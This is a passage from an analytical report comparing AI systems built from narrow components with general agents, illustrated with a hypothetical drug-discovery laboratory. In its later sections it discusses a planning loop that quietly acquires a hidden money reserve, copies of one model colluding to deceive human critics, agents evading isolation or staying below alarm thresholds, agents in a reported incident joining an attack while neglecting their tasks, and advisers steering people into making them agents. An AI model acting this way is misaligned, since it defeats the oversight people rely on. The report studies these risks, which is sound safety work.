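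They got a better result by training the network further on the first family before pruning it. This training penalised the total strength of each neuron's connections, which concentrated the useful computation in fewer neurons. The network could then tolerate more pruning, and the researchers couldn't recover the second family at any level of pruning. This is encouraging evidence that developers can remove a skill thoroughly, but the networks were tiny and the skills were unusually well defined.

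Pruning also did well at making models smaller on more realistic tasks. Michaud and colleagues compared it with training from scratch and with distilling a larger network into a new, smaller one. To recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy, pruning needed fewer neurons and training examples than either alternative. To predict Python code, they pruned a language model with about a billion parameters and retrained it briefly, which again took less data for a given size and accuracy.

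However, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, once the researchers had retrained the models. The method evidently hadn't found a separate set of Python neurons. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test what the pruned language models could still do outside Python, so the experiment shows that pruning can make a model smaller, but not that it narrows the model's abilities.

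They think the prospects for narrow AI depend on what general intelligence in these models consists of. If it is a large collection of circuits for particular tasks, developers should be able to move the relevant ones into a small system. If it comes from a single general algorithm, a narrow system that performs as well as a general one could be much harder to build.

### Comparing the ways to make a system narrow

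Developers can also filter certain subjects out of the training data before they train a general model. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues did this in 2025 with text about dangerous biology. Their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text and seemed to lose no unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. Similarly, a planner trained without toxicology data could use a toxicology paper that another component sent it.

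Unlearning tries to remove knowledge after training. It is much cheaper than training a new model, but it often suppresses knowledge without deleting it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in 2024 by retraining models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, which they couldn't have guessed from the retraining data.

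Distillation, which trains a new network on a larger model's answers, gives developers more control because they choose which answers the network sees. Drexler thought in 2019 that extracting a skill from a trained system could be easier than learning it from experience, and that a compact system could receive the skill without the original's other knowledge and goals. However, a network can pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this happens mainly when the new network and the larger one start from the same base model, so it is safer if they don't share one.

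| Method | What it removes | Main cost | Does the ability return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on one subject | Whatever the subject's data can't teach | A full training run; some skills may be too hard to learn alone | Only if someone teaches it |
| Filtering the data | Chosen subjects, as far as the filter recognises them | A new general model | Slowly with retraining; at once if the prompt supplies the information |
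| Distillation into a new network | Whatever the larger model's chosen answers don't convey | Running the larger model and training the new one; more data than pruning in the tests by Michaud and colleagues | Probably only with new teaching, if nothing unwanted came across |
| Pruning | Neurons, and some of the skills that used them | Little, if a general model already exists | Often in part in small test networks, but not after the extra training step |
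| Unlearning | Access to selected knowledge | Light further training | Often quickly |

The methods that remove abilities most reliably involve training a new network. They also cost the most, which helps explain why developers often settle for giving an existing model a narrow task. A team can combine methods, for example by distilling a filtered model, but the result still needs tests outside its task because a small model may have kept the ability that worries the team.

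### Which parts of the laboratory can be narrow?

The temperature controller and the robot scheduler can both have narrow abilities. A few lines of code can control the heater, and an ordinary search program can fit jobs into a timetable, so neither component needs a language model. If the team used one for convenience, the component would have abilities its job doesn't require.

The property predictor can also be narrow, as long as the team trains it on molecules and measurements. It might capture a lot of chemistry, but it would have no way to represent an email. A predictor adapted from a general language model could return the same three numbers and look identical from outside. But if someone reconnected the model inside it to a text output, its output would no longer be limited to those numbers.

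For the molecule generator, the team could use a network that reads and writes only chemical structures. It couldn't plan a crime or persuade a chemist with an argument. It would still need broad abilities within chemistry, because a generator limited to safe and familiar molecules would be of little use in finding new drugs. The list of stocked reactants restricts what the generator may propose, but it doesn't remove what the network has learned about other molecules.

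The team could train the synthesis planner on reaction records or build it on a foundation model. A planner trained on reaction records can be fairly narrow in ability. One built on a foundation model may cope better with unusual targets or instructions in ordinary language, but it is narrow only in its assignment. To get some of both advantages, the team could try asking a general model for thousands of routes, having chemists and simulations check them, and training a new network on the good ones. The new network would accept one molecular structure and return routes in chemical notation. It would probably lack some of the larger model's skill, and the checks would have to be good, since the experiments with bad advice show how much damage subtly wrong examples can do.

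If the team keeps using the foundation model, it has to limit the planner by controlling its inputs and outputs. The script should pass the planner only molecular structures and reject any output that isn't a route in the agreed notation. These restrictions leave little room for a misaligned answer about making money, but they don't stop a misaligned planner from choosing a bad route. The team should also repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the underlying model, because the planner's abilities might change even if its instructions stay the same.

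## Can components that are each safe form an unsafe system?

Even if the team makes all five components as narrow as it can and each one passes its tests, the laboratory could still burn down. Its safety also depends on how the components affect one another, the chemist, the robots and the chemicals, which tests of single components don't cover.

### Working parts and a lost spacecraft

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings. As Dobbe explains her view, engineers can assess a single part's reliability by itself, but to judge safety they have to examine how all the parts, including the people, work together. Reliability used to be a good substitute for safety because most accidents began when something broke. In systems that use software, many accidents happen even though every part works as designed.

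NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably such a case. It disappeared during its descent in December 1999 and sent back no data, so a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory inferred the most likely cause from the design and from tests. Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect the ground, so that the software could shut down the engines on landing. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and tests showed that the jolt could produce a brief false signal. The software would have stored this signal and shut down the engines as soon as it began to act on touchdown signals, at 40 metres. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 80 kilometres per hour.

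The legs unfolded as intended, and the sensors behaved as such sensors normally do. The software met its written requirements, which didn't cover false signals. A test of the whole landing sequence might have revealed the problem, but the engineers had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly for that test. They corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the leg-unfolding part of the test. A contract between the sensor and the software would have helped only if its author had known about the jolt from the legs unfolding.

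### Programs that sold to one another

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the regulators' report, a fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

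High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a rule based on volume seems cautious. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then trade the same contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new buyer has arrived. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% at its lowest point, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading ended the fall in that market.

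The selling program kept to its 9% target and the fast traders' programs kept their holdings small, but nobody had specified how the market as a whole should behave. The futures exchange disputed how much the selling program contributed to the crash, and a trader in London later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders. The 9% rule may therefore be only part of the explanation, but the crash is hard to explain from any one program's behaviour.

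Feedback can also work slowly. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that once people use a model's predictions, they change the data collected later. In the component laboratory, the generator proposes molecules that the property predictor rates highly, and the robots make and measure only some of those. If the team trains each new predictor mainly on recent measurements, it will learn less and less about other kinds of molecule, but it could still pass every test that uses recent data.

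### A hazard analysis of two components

Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such problems before an accident. Analysts use it to look for ways that control of a hazardous process could be inadequate, whether or not anything breaks. The robot scheduler and the temperature controller are an example.

Suppose the chemist has approved a route that warms a liquid to 70 °C and then pumps in a second reagent over an hour. At 70 °C the reagent reacts as fast as it arrives, so the reaction releases heat slowly. In a cold liquid the reagent hardly reacts, so it builds up. The scheduler starts the pump 30 minutes after the heater because the route allows 30 minutes for warming.

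**Step 1 is to define the losses and hazards.** The loss is an injury or a fire. The hazard is a vessel that contains enough unreacted reagent to boil over if it all reacts at once. The team's safety constraint is therefore that the pump must not run unless the liquid is close to 70 °C.

**Step 2: draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who or what gives each command, and what information comes back:

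```
chemist --> scheduler  --> pump        --> vessel
            controller --> heater      --> vessel
            controller <-- thermometer <-- vessel
```

The system diagram should include the chemist as well as the software. Dobbe criticises the *International AI Safety Report* for defining a system as models, interfaces and filters, and leaving out the people who use them.

**Step 3: look for unsafe commands.** For each command, the analyst asks the same four questions:

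| Command | Could it be unsafe not to give it? | Could it be unsafe to give it? | What if it comes at the wrong time? | What if it stops too soon or lasts too long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler: run the pump | No, the reaction just doesn't start | Yes, if the stirrer has stopped and the reagent collects in one place | Too early, and reagent builds up in cold liquid | Too long, and reagent builds up after the liquid has cooled |
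| Controller: heat the vessel | Yes, if the pump is running and the liquid cools | Yes, if unreacted reagent has already built up | Too late, and the pump starts while the liquid is cold | Too soon, and the liquid cools while the pump is running |

**Step 4 is to find out how each unsafe command could come about.** A larger batch than usual might take 50 minutes to warm up. The scheduler receives no temperature reading, so it starts the pump after 30 minutes, and unreacted reagent builds up for 20 minutes. As the liquid warms, the reagent begins to react all at once. The controller turns the heater off when the reading passes 70 °C, but it cannot cool the vessel. The scheduler has followed the approved route and the controller has stayed below its power ceiling. The controller's contract depended on the reaction giving off less heat than the vessel loses, which was true of the reaction the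 chemist approved but not of the one that took place.

In another scenario, the thermometer's wire breaks. The controller cuts the heat, as its specification requires, and the vessel cools while the pump keeps running. When someone repairs the wire and restarts the controller, it heats a vessel full of unreacted reagent. The rule that makes the controller safe on its own has helped cause an accident.

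The team could prevent both accidents with a switch that lets the pump run only while the temperature reading is close to its setting. Attaching the switch to the pump would be better than giving the scheduler the reading. The scheduler lacks the reading because of the principle of least privilege, which limits what an attacker could do with the scheduler.

STPA depends on the analyst knowing that cold reagent builds up, and chemists may not know this about a new reaction. It also suits a fixed script better than an orchestrator, because an orchestrator has no single control diagram for the analyst to draw in the second step.

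### Twenty steps at 99%

Small error rates also add up in a long chain. If a job has twenty steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

0.99²⁰ = 0.818

or 81.8%. For the whole job to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

This calculation can overstate the failure rate if the steps share a model. In the extreme case, all twenty steps fail on the same 1% of jobs, so 99% of jobs still succeed.

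The danger of a shared model lies in the checks. Suppose a planner gives a bad route 1% of the time and a checker misses 1% of bad routes. If the errors are independent, a bad route gets through once in 10,000 jobs. Now suppose both components use the same foundation model, and 30% of the planner's errors come from a gap in its knowledge that the checker shares. The checker misses all of those and 1% of the others, so the rate becomes

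0.01 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.00307

or about 31 in 10,000. Separate tests of the planner and checker would give 99% for each in either case.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recommends redundancy and consensus to make such systems more reliable. If three models are each independently wrong 5% of the time, a majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. But if they all fail on the same questions, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time, and their agreement makes the answer look more certain than it is. Using models from different developers probably helps, but less than one might hope. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues reported that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

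### How teams of language models fail

The most detailed records of failure in combined AI systems come from teams of language-model agents. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted such failures into 14 types, a classification they named MAST. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version, for which experts examined five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks. The dataset has since grown to 1,642 traces, or records of complete runs, from seven frameworks, with a language model doing the labelling. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares for a version with over 200 traces, and *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains the categories:

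| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design and specification | 41.8% | An agent violates its task or role; the system has no rule for when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | An agent ignores another's input, drifts from the task or restarts the conversation |
| Verification | 21.3% | The system doesn't check a result, or a check accepts a wrong one |

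"Misalignment" here means poor coordination, not malice. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents and attributed 32.3% of their failures to misalignment between them. Withholding information accounted for 0.8%, drifting from the task for 7.4%, and proceeding without asking about something unclear for 6.8%. Verification failures strongly predicted that the whole task would fail.

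Some of these problems are easy to detect. *MASLab* (2025) examined one unusually poor case, in which a fairly small model had to recruit a team of agents by listing them in a fixed format. Format errors caused 57% of the failures on a set of mathematics problems. The component laboratory's script would reject a malformed output like this, but it would still have no route to pass on.

Other failures are easy to mistake for success. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that had to agree on a probability. In one case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Each message in such a chain can have the right format, so a script that checks only format would miss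 the failure.

Cemri and colleagues tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but these weren't enough to solve the problems. They expect that better models alone won't be enough either, because an organisation of capable people can still fail if it is badly structured. *The Ineliminable Anchor* suggests putting human judgement at three points that match the three categories: the instructions for each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the final result.

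These records measure how often agents fail to finish a task, not how often they cause harm. The older records also come from language models that newer ones have surpassed. Because the models in these records talk to one another fairly freely, the records are better evidence about orchestrated systems than about five components joined by a fixed script.

The agents in MAST's data shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that work for different people and keep private information. Some of MAST's failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, can't occur in this setting, but new ones appear because the agents serve different interests. For example, if a supplier's sales agent reveals to the laboratory's purchasing agent during a negotiation that the supplier has too much stock, it helps the laboratory but fails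 the supplier, so whether the system worked depends on which owner is judging it.

### Can bounded components add up to an agent?

Components could also act together as a single agent. For example, a planner might run for an hour and return a plan, and an executor might carry out the next step of a plan and stop. Both perform bounded tasks, so both could be services in Drexler's model. A few lines of code can run them in a loop that plans, acts, records the result and plans again. The loop could work for ten years on a request such as "find a drug for this disease".

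The planner can return ambitious plans even though each of its runs is short. Suppose it ranks plans by their predicted chance of producing a drug. One plan has a 30% chance. Adding a hidden reserve of money, in case the company cancels the project, raises the chance to 35%, so the planner returns the version with the reserve. The planner gains nothing from the money, since its run is about to end, but it ranks plans by the goal in the request, which extends for years. The resulting plan includes acquiring resources, although neither component has a reason of its own to acquire them.

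Supporters of the component approach can reply that, as in an open agency, people can read and reject a written plan, and the planner has no lasting goal to protect. The developers also haven't trained the loop as a whole to achieve its ten-year result. In Drexler's account of medical research, people set the overall goal and break it into smaller tasks. If the chemist asks the planner to choose the next three experiments within a given budget, and the planner ranks the options by what they would reveal about the disease, a hidden reserve doesn't raise a plan's score.

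This reply describes a careful laboratory. Without any new invention, a hurried one could stop reading the plans, let the planner write them in a form that only the executor can use, and connect both components to the internet. If the laboratory then trains the planner on the results of whole projects, this training may also give the planner a long horizon.

Drexler calls it circular to argue that a collection of services would turn itself into an agent to gain power, because it would already need an agent's will to do so. He is right, but a programmer can turn the services into an agent by writing the loop. Dividing a system into bounded components therefore protects people only if they also keep the requests bounded. Otherwise, the loop needs the same safety analysis as the single-agent laboratory, even if each component is bounded.

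### Would the components collude?

A chemist who can't understand every plan may rely on other models to criticise the plans, but this fails if the critics help the planner deceive people. Drexler lists five conditions that make such collusion easier and five that make it harder. He was considering very capable question-answering systems that people don't fully trust. The last column applies his conditions to a planner and critics that are all copies of one foundation model.

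| Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Adding copies may not help, because they may all respond alike |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can spoil it | The designers can still let any one critic block a plan |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Training is identical; only the instructions differ |
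| Repeated decisions that everyone can see | Single decisions, mostly hidden | The designers can erase memory and hide other decisions |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Each copy has a good model of the others: itself |

Drexler thinks designers would often have other reasons to choose conditions that make collusion between systems harder. Different systems propose better alternatives, several critics find more faults, and a fixed system with no memory can work on many separate problems. He argues that adding more untrusted systems to such an arrangement can make the whole safer.

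His argument depends heavily on diversity. Suppose each of twenty critics has a 90% chance of going along with a deceptive plan. If they decide independently, at least one objects about 88% of the time. If they are copies that always respond the same way to the same plan, they object only 10% of the time.

Drexler also considers a worst case in which isolated superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and decide to cooperate without exchanging messages. He answers that they would also infer that systems unlike them exist, including opponents and judges, and would realise that deception is risky. This answer does not work for identical copies.

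Copies won't necessarily collude. They need a reason to deceive people, and a critic told to find faults may simply find them. Two copies that miss the same fault can appear to be colluding when they only share a gap in their knowledge. The chemist gets a bad plan either way, but better instructions might fix a lack of effort and won't supply missing knowledge.

Tomašev and colleagues, by contrast, list similarity among the advantages that AI agents have over human organisations, because copies of one base model may have fewer conflicts with one another. They also warn about tacit collusion, in which pricing programs learn to keep prices high just by observing the market. Blocking messages between components therefore isn't always enough. Agents may also find a way to exchange messages when a developer means to isolate them, as the Hugging Face incident showed. The laboratory's team could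 use critic models with different training, erase their memory after each plan and keep some checks, such as the hazard list, in ordinary code.

### Patchwork AGI

Collusion and planning loops concern systems that someone built for a purpose. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask whether general intelligence could also emerge from a network that nobody designed as a whole. They define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, this ability first appears in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

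The mechanism is a division of labour. An agent that can't do a job passes it to one with better skills or tools, or splits it up and passes on the pieces. In their example, a user needs a financial report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
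4. Agent A combines the results into a report.

No agent in the group could have produced the report alone. Cost encourages this arrangement because the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Shared protocols let agents find and use one another's skills. The network's abilities could grow slowly as people add agents, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Humans could also be part of the network if the agents set the objectives and hire them for narrow tasks.

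The financial report shows that a group can do what its members can't, but producing a report falls far short of general intelligence. Similarly, the component laboratory makes drugs that none of its five parts could make alone, but it can't do anything else. The hypothesis goes further and holds that such combinations could eventually cover nearly everything people do. Tomašev and colleagues argue that this is plausible but don't demonstrate it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a related possibility, large collectives of agents, as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence.

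There might be no clear moment when a patchwork arrives, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs. One is that the network routinely solves problems in many fields that no member could solve alone. Others are that the best groups can do increasingly difficult tasks and that new collaborations produce new abilities faster. A map of who exchanges messages with whom might also show a stable, busy cluster forming, which they call an "intelligence core".

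They propose four layers of safeguards:

- **Market design.** Agents trade services inside a controlled environment with monitored connections to the outside. Each has an identity linked to a legal owner and may have to deposit money that it forfeits for harmful conduct. Circuit breakers slow or stop activity when it accelerates suddenly, much as the five-second pause did in 2010.
- **Safety of each agent.** Agents must resist manipulation, run in their own restricted environment and stop when an authorised person tells them to.
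- **Monitoring.** Software watches for the signs of a patchwork, testers attack groups as well as single agents, and independent people can intervene.
- **Regulation.** Law assigns liability for what groups do, insurers charge more for risky agents, and governments coordinate across borders.

Tomašev and colleagues think a network might be easier to govern than one large model, because its interactions are visible from outside. They also point out serious difficulties. The network is useful only if it can affect the outside world, and every connection that allows this is also a possible escape route. Human reviewers may not be able to keep up. Agents may learn to stay just below a fixed alarm threshold, so some thresholds have to change and remain secret. Safe agents may cost more to run and lose business to careless ones. Whoever captures the central controls could disable or misuse them.

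Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the four layers protect people well only if they fail for largely unrelated reasons. The same condition applies to the planner and its checker. If the agents, monitors and automated judges all use one foundation model, the four layers may provide much less protection than they appear to.

### When coordination starts without new agents

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a theoretical model of one way coordination could begin. Agents repeatedly meet in pairs, and each chooses to "go" or "defer". If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Two agents working on the same file are in a similar position, since they do better if one writes while the other waits.

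Without roles, the balanced strategy is to choose at random, which earns 2.5 points on average. To do better, the agents need a signal for who should go. In the model, each agent carries an identity that reflects its past choices, and its partner gets a noisy view of it. Agents that have often gone before tend to go again, which strengthens the difference. Whether roles last depends on a product:

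loop gain = persistence of identities × skill at reading signals × quality of matching and signals × strength of the role convention

Small differences between agents fade if the gain is below 1, but if it is above 1 they grow until the population divides into roles that nobody assigned. Suppose the gain is 0.6 when the platform pairs agents at random. If the platform instead pairs agents at the top of the ranking with those at the bottom, the third factor can double. The gain is then 1.2, and the population divides into roles even though the agents themselves have not changed.

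Puelma Touzel concludes that tests of each agent's abilities won't detect this change. An operator could cause it by improving the routing or the protocol. In some versions of the model, many roles appear one after another, which gives a monitor time to react. In others, they appear all at once. A monitor might be able to predict which will happen from the spread of identities before any roles form, but it would need data from the platform's operator, who may have little reason to share it.

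This result is a precise example of a change in the whole that no test of the parts can find, much as tests of the lander's separate parts missed the stored signal. But it comes from equations and simulations in which "coordination" means taking complementary roles in a simple game, so it doesn't show that a network of real agents would become generally intelligent or dangerous.

The model also requires a minimum ability to read signals, below which even the best matching can't produce lasting roles. The laboratory's temperature controller is below that minimum because it can't observe other components at all. Language-model agents with a shared log could be above it, so a team that changes how such agents exchange work should retest the whole group, even if it hasn't changed any of the agents.

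## Do general agents outperform systems of components?

The component laboratory needs a temperature switch on its pump, a chemist to approve each molecule, and new tests whenever someone changes how the parts pass work to each other. These precautions take time and money. If a single-agent laboratory finds drugs faster or more cheaply, competing companies will probably build one, even if they accept every safety argument for components.

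### Why an agent might beat an adviser

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that systems that act will outcompete systems that only give advice, such as Google Maps, Karnofsky's example. He expects agents to become more intelligent and to be worth more to their owners.

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose the laboratory takes ten hours to design and test a molecule: four for the software, four for the robots and two for the chemist's approval. If better programs cut the software's time to nearly zero, the cycle takes about six hours, a third of which is the chemist's. If better robots then cut their time to one hour, the cycle takes about three hours, two of which are the chemist's. Each improvement makes it more tempting to remove the chemist,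 because the two-hour approval limits the laboratory to five times its original speed.

The chemist's checks may also become less useful. Branwen describes chess tournaments in which players could consult programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

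Branwen's argument about intelligence starts from the fact that a system can learn faster if it chooses its own data. Suppose a catalyst breaks down above some temperature, and a laboratory wants to find the limit among 1,000 possible settings. It can find the limit in about ten experiments if it always tests the middle of the remaining range, but it would need nearly a thousand if it had to choose every experiment in advance. Branwen adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has learned when not to act.

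This second argument supports less than it seems to, because Branwen counts almost any choice as agency, including a network's choice of which part of an image to process most carefully. A component can choose ten experiments in a row, report the breakdown temperature and stop. It needs some freedom to act, but it doesn't need a wide range of tasks or a goal that extends over years. The economic argument is more serious because it applies to any check that takes a person's time.

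In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that good advice could turn an adviser into an agent. Suppose someone asks a planning system for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. The system is one of those resources, possibly the most capable, so for many goals the best plan is to let it pursue the goal directly. The plan might not mention this, and might instead lead people to consult the system at every step and do whatever it recommends. A reader objected that a system told to do a finite job and stop wouldn't create an agent that kept going. The reply was that a system told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest one that turned it into an agent.

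The laboratory's synthesis planner couldn't suggest this, because it can return only chemical routes. A general planner in an open agency could suggest it, and a person would then have to reject the plan. If the plan were the most effective, a competitor might accept it.

### Can limited parts match a unified system?

Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after several conversations with Drexler. He was broadly sympathetic to the forecast that AI services would replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought the approach faced a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

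Ngo gave his own essay as an example of a task that is hard to divide. While writing, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he kept revising. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote about them. A system might still have internal parts, but he expected developers to get better results by letting training determine those parts than by designing them for people to understand. If many services need the same abilities, putting those abilities in one system may also be more efficient.

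An overseer also has to combine the services for each new task. Ngo thought it would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out complex plans. It could then be dangerous in the same way as a general agent, with the services as its tools.

Nate Soares made a similar objection in a reply to Drexler. He expected that dividing a system into services would either leave out what makes intelligence powerful or put so much general ability into one service that it would contain the whole alignment problem. (The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue what people want.) A developer who accepted this could still limit that service's access or demand a proof for each of its plans. Soares thought such measures were attempts to avoid the central problem and didn't expect them to work.

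The component laboratory avoids some of this difficulty by leaving the hardest decisions to people. Its planner finds routes to a molecule, but the chemist decides which disease mechanism to investigate and what a failed experiment means. These decisions are also the hardest to divide into specified tasks. If a general agent could make them well, the component laboratory would be at a disadvantage, and giving them to one of its components would bring back Ngo's dilemma.

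### Stein's paradox and the value of pooled data

There is also a statistical argument for learning many things together. Suppose the laboratory measures three unrelated quantities once each: the potency of one molecule, the solubility of another and the yield of a reaction. Each is on a scale where 0 is the chemist's earlier guess, and the measurement errors are independent and bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. The James–Stein estimator instead moves every measurement towards 0 by an amount that depends on all of them. For *k* measurements, where *k* is at least 3:

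estimate of quantity *i* = [1 − (*k* − 2) / (*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*ₖ²)] × *x*ᵢ

If the measurements are 2, 1 and −1, the factor in brackets is 1 − 1/6, so the estimates are about 1.67, 0.83 and −0.83. Whatever the true values are, estimates made this way have a lower total squared error on average than the raw measurements. This is called Stein's paradox because it seems strange that a reaction's yield should affect the estimate of an unrelated molecule's potency.

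El-Mhamdi and colleagues present the paradox as an argument against their own preference for specialised systems. They overstate it slightly by claiming a better estimate for each set of data. The standard theorem guarantees only lower total expected error, so one of the three estimates can get worse. The benefit also nearly disappears when the guesses are poor. With measurements of 20, 10 and −10, the factor is 1 − 1/600, so the estimates barely change. The theorem therefore shows that learning separately can waste information, but not that one huge model will be much better than several small ones.

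El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't account for the computation required and assumes that all the data can be trusted. Developers of general models collect data from across the web, including doubtful sources, and malicious examples are harder to find among such varied material. More parameters also make it easier for an attacker to influence a model unnoticed. A planner trained only on reaction records that chemists have checked would be much less exposed to such attacks. It would also have less data to learn from, so the laboratory would give up some accuracy for security.

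### What would buyers choose?

Drexler answers the economic argument by saying that people would buy an agent for particular services, such as proving a theorem, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that none of these requires every ability an AI system could have. He intends "comprehensive" services to cover the same range as "general" intelligence, including coordinating other services behind a single interface. Anyone who thinks an agent could do more must therefore show that services can't be combined, or that combining them is too inefficient.

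Drexler thinks people can also keep control of strategy without slowing the response to events. The United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, yet that strategy allows an immediate counterattack. The chemist could similarly approve a class of molecules in advance, which would remove most of the two-hour delay but make the check less thorough. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

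Ngo is less confident about this. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's advice, there may be little reason to keep the executive, and someone may give the system an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Drexler may be right that executives won't volunteer to be replaced, but shareholders could replace them, or buy shares in a company that has already replaced its own.

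Economists have studied a similar question about companies. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson recalls Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would come to dominate each industry. Most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become that large, because size is efficient only under certain conditions. A firm benefits from doing a job itself if the job needs close coordination with its main decisions, or if a contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise it is usually better off buying from someone else. By this reasoning, the laboratory should buy its property predictor, whose inputs and outputs are easy to specify, but it might keep the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results in one system.

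Hanson quotes critics who doubt that the comparison applies to AI. The researcher Rohin Shah expected that once anyone could build a unified agent, it would outperform services at most tasks. His reason was that in vision and language, networks trained on a whole task had beaten systems that people divided into stages. Peter McCluskey thought that human checks on each subtask might delay a cure for cancer by hours or months. Hanson replies that even the best learning systems have a lot of structure, and that much larger ones will need more.

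A developer can also train a model once and use it for thousands of tasks, which favours large models. Companies have no equivalent, because they can't copy an employee's knowledge into every other employee.

Specialists can still be useful when a general agent is better at everything. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. Suppose the agent can either plan 10 routes or make 100 property predictions in an hour, while a small predictor can make 50 predictions but can't plan routes. The agent is twice as fast at predicting, but in each hour it spends on predictions it could have planned 10 routes, so it should leave the predictions to the predictor. The theory applies less directly to software because a laboratory can run a second copy of the agent, so in the long run the specialist also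 has to be cheaper per prediction. Small models often are cheaper for routine jobs, which is why Belcak and colleagues recommend them for most of the work in agent systems.

### What foundation models changed

Drexler published his report in early 2019, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could attempt several tasks without training for each one. He imagined developers building many systems for separate tasks. Instead, a few companies trained foundation models, and other developers adapted them for tasks such as translation and programming. The efficiency gains from sharing abilities across tasks, which Ngo described, turned out to be very large.

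Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, reassessed Drexler's report in 2023. He thought it needed an update to include foundation models, but that its core could still be right. Although GPT-4 was very general, he regarded it as a bounded service that answered requests, not an agent that coordinated its copies to reach a long-term goal. His critics replied that the copies had the same memories, largely the same values, and no separate factions. If such a system pursued a goal, they expected it to act much more like one agent than a reader of the report would have predicted.

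Neither side could test this with the systems of 2023. In the Hugging Face incident three years later, more than half of the agents joined the attack, and some neglected their own tasks to do so. This is closer to what the critics expected, although hundreds of agents didn't join.

General models have also outperformed specialised systems in some fields. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handles geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary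 language and kept to the contestants' time limit. AlphaProof still had one advantage, because a computer could check its formal proofs, while people had to grade the language models' answers.

A more general model also outperformed a specialized system in competitive programming. OpenAI gave a version of its o1 model extra training in programming and a hand-written strategy for choosing which solutions to submit. This system scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, around the middle of the field. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the more general model, o3, scored about 395 on the same problems without the hand-written strategy, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

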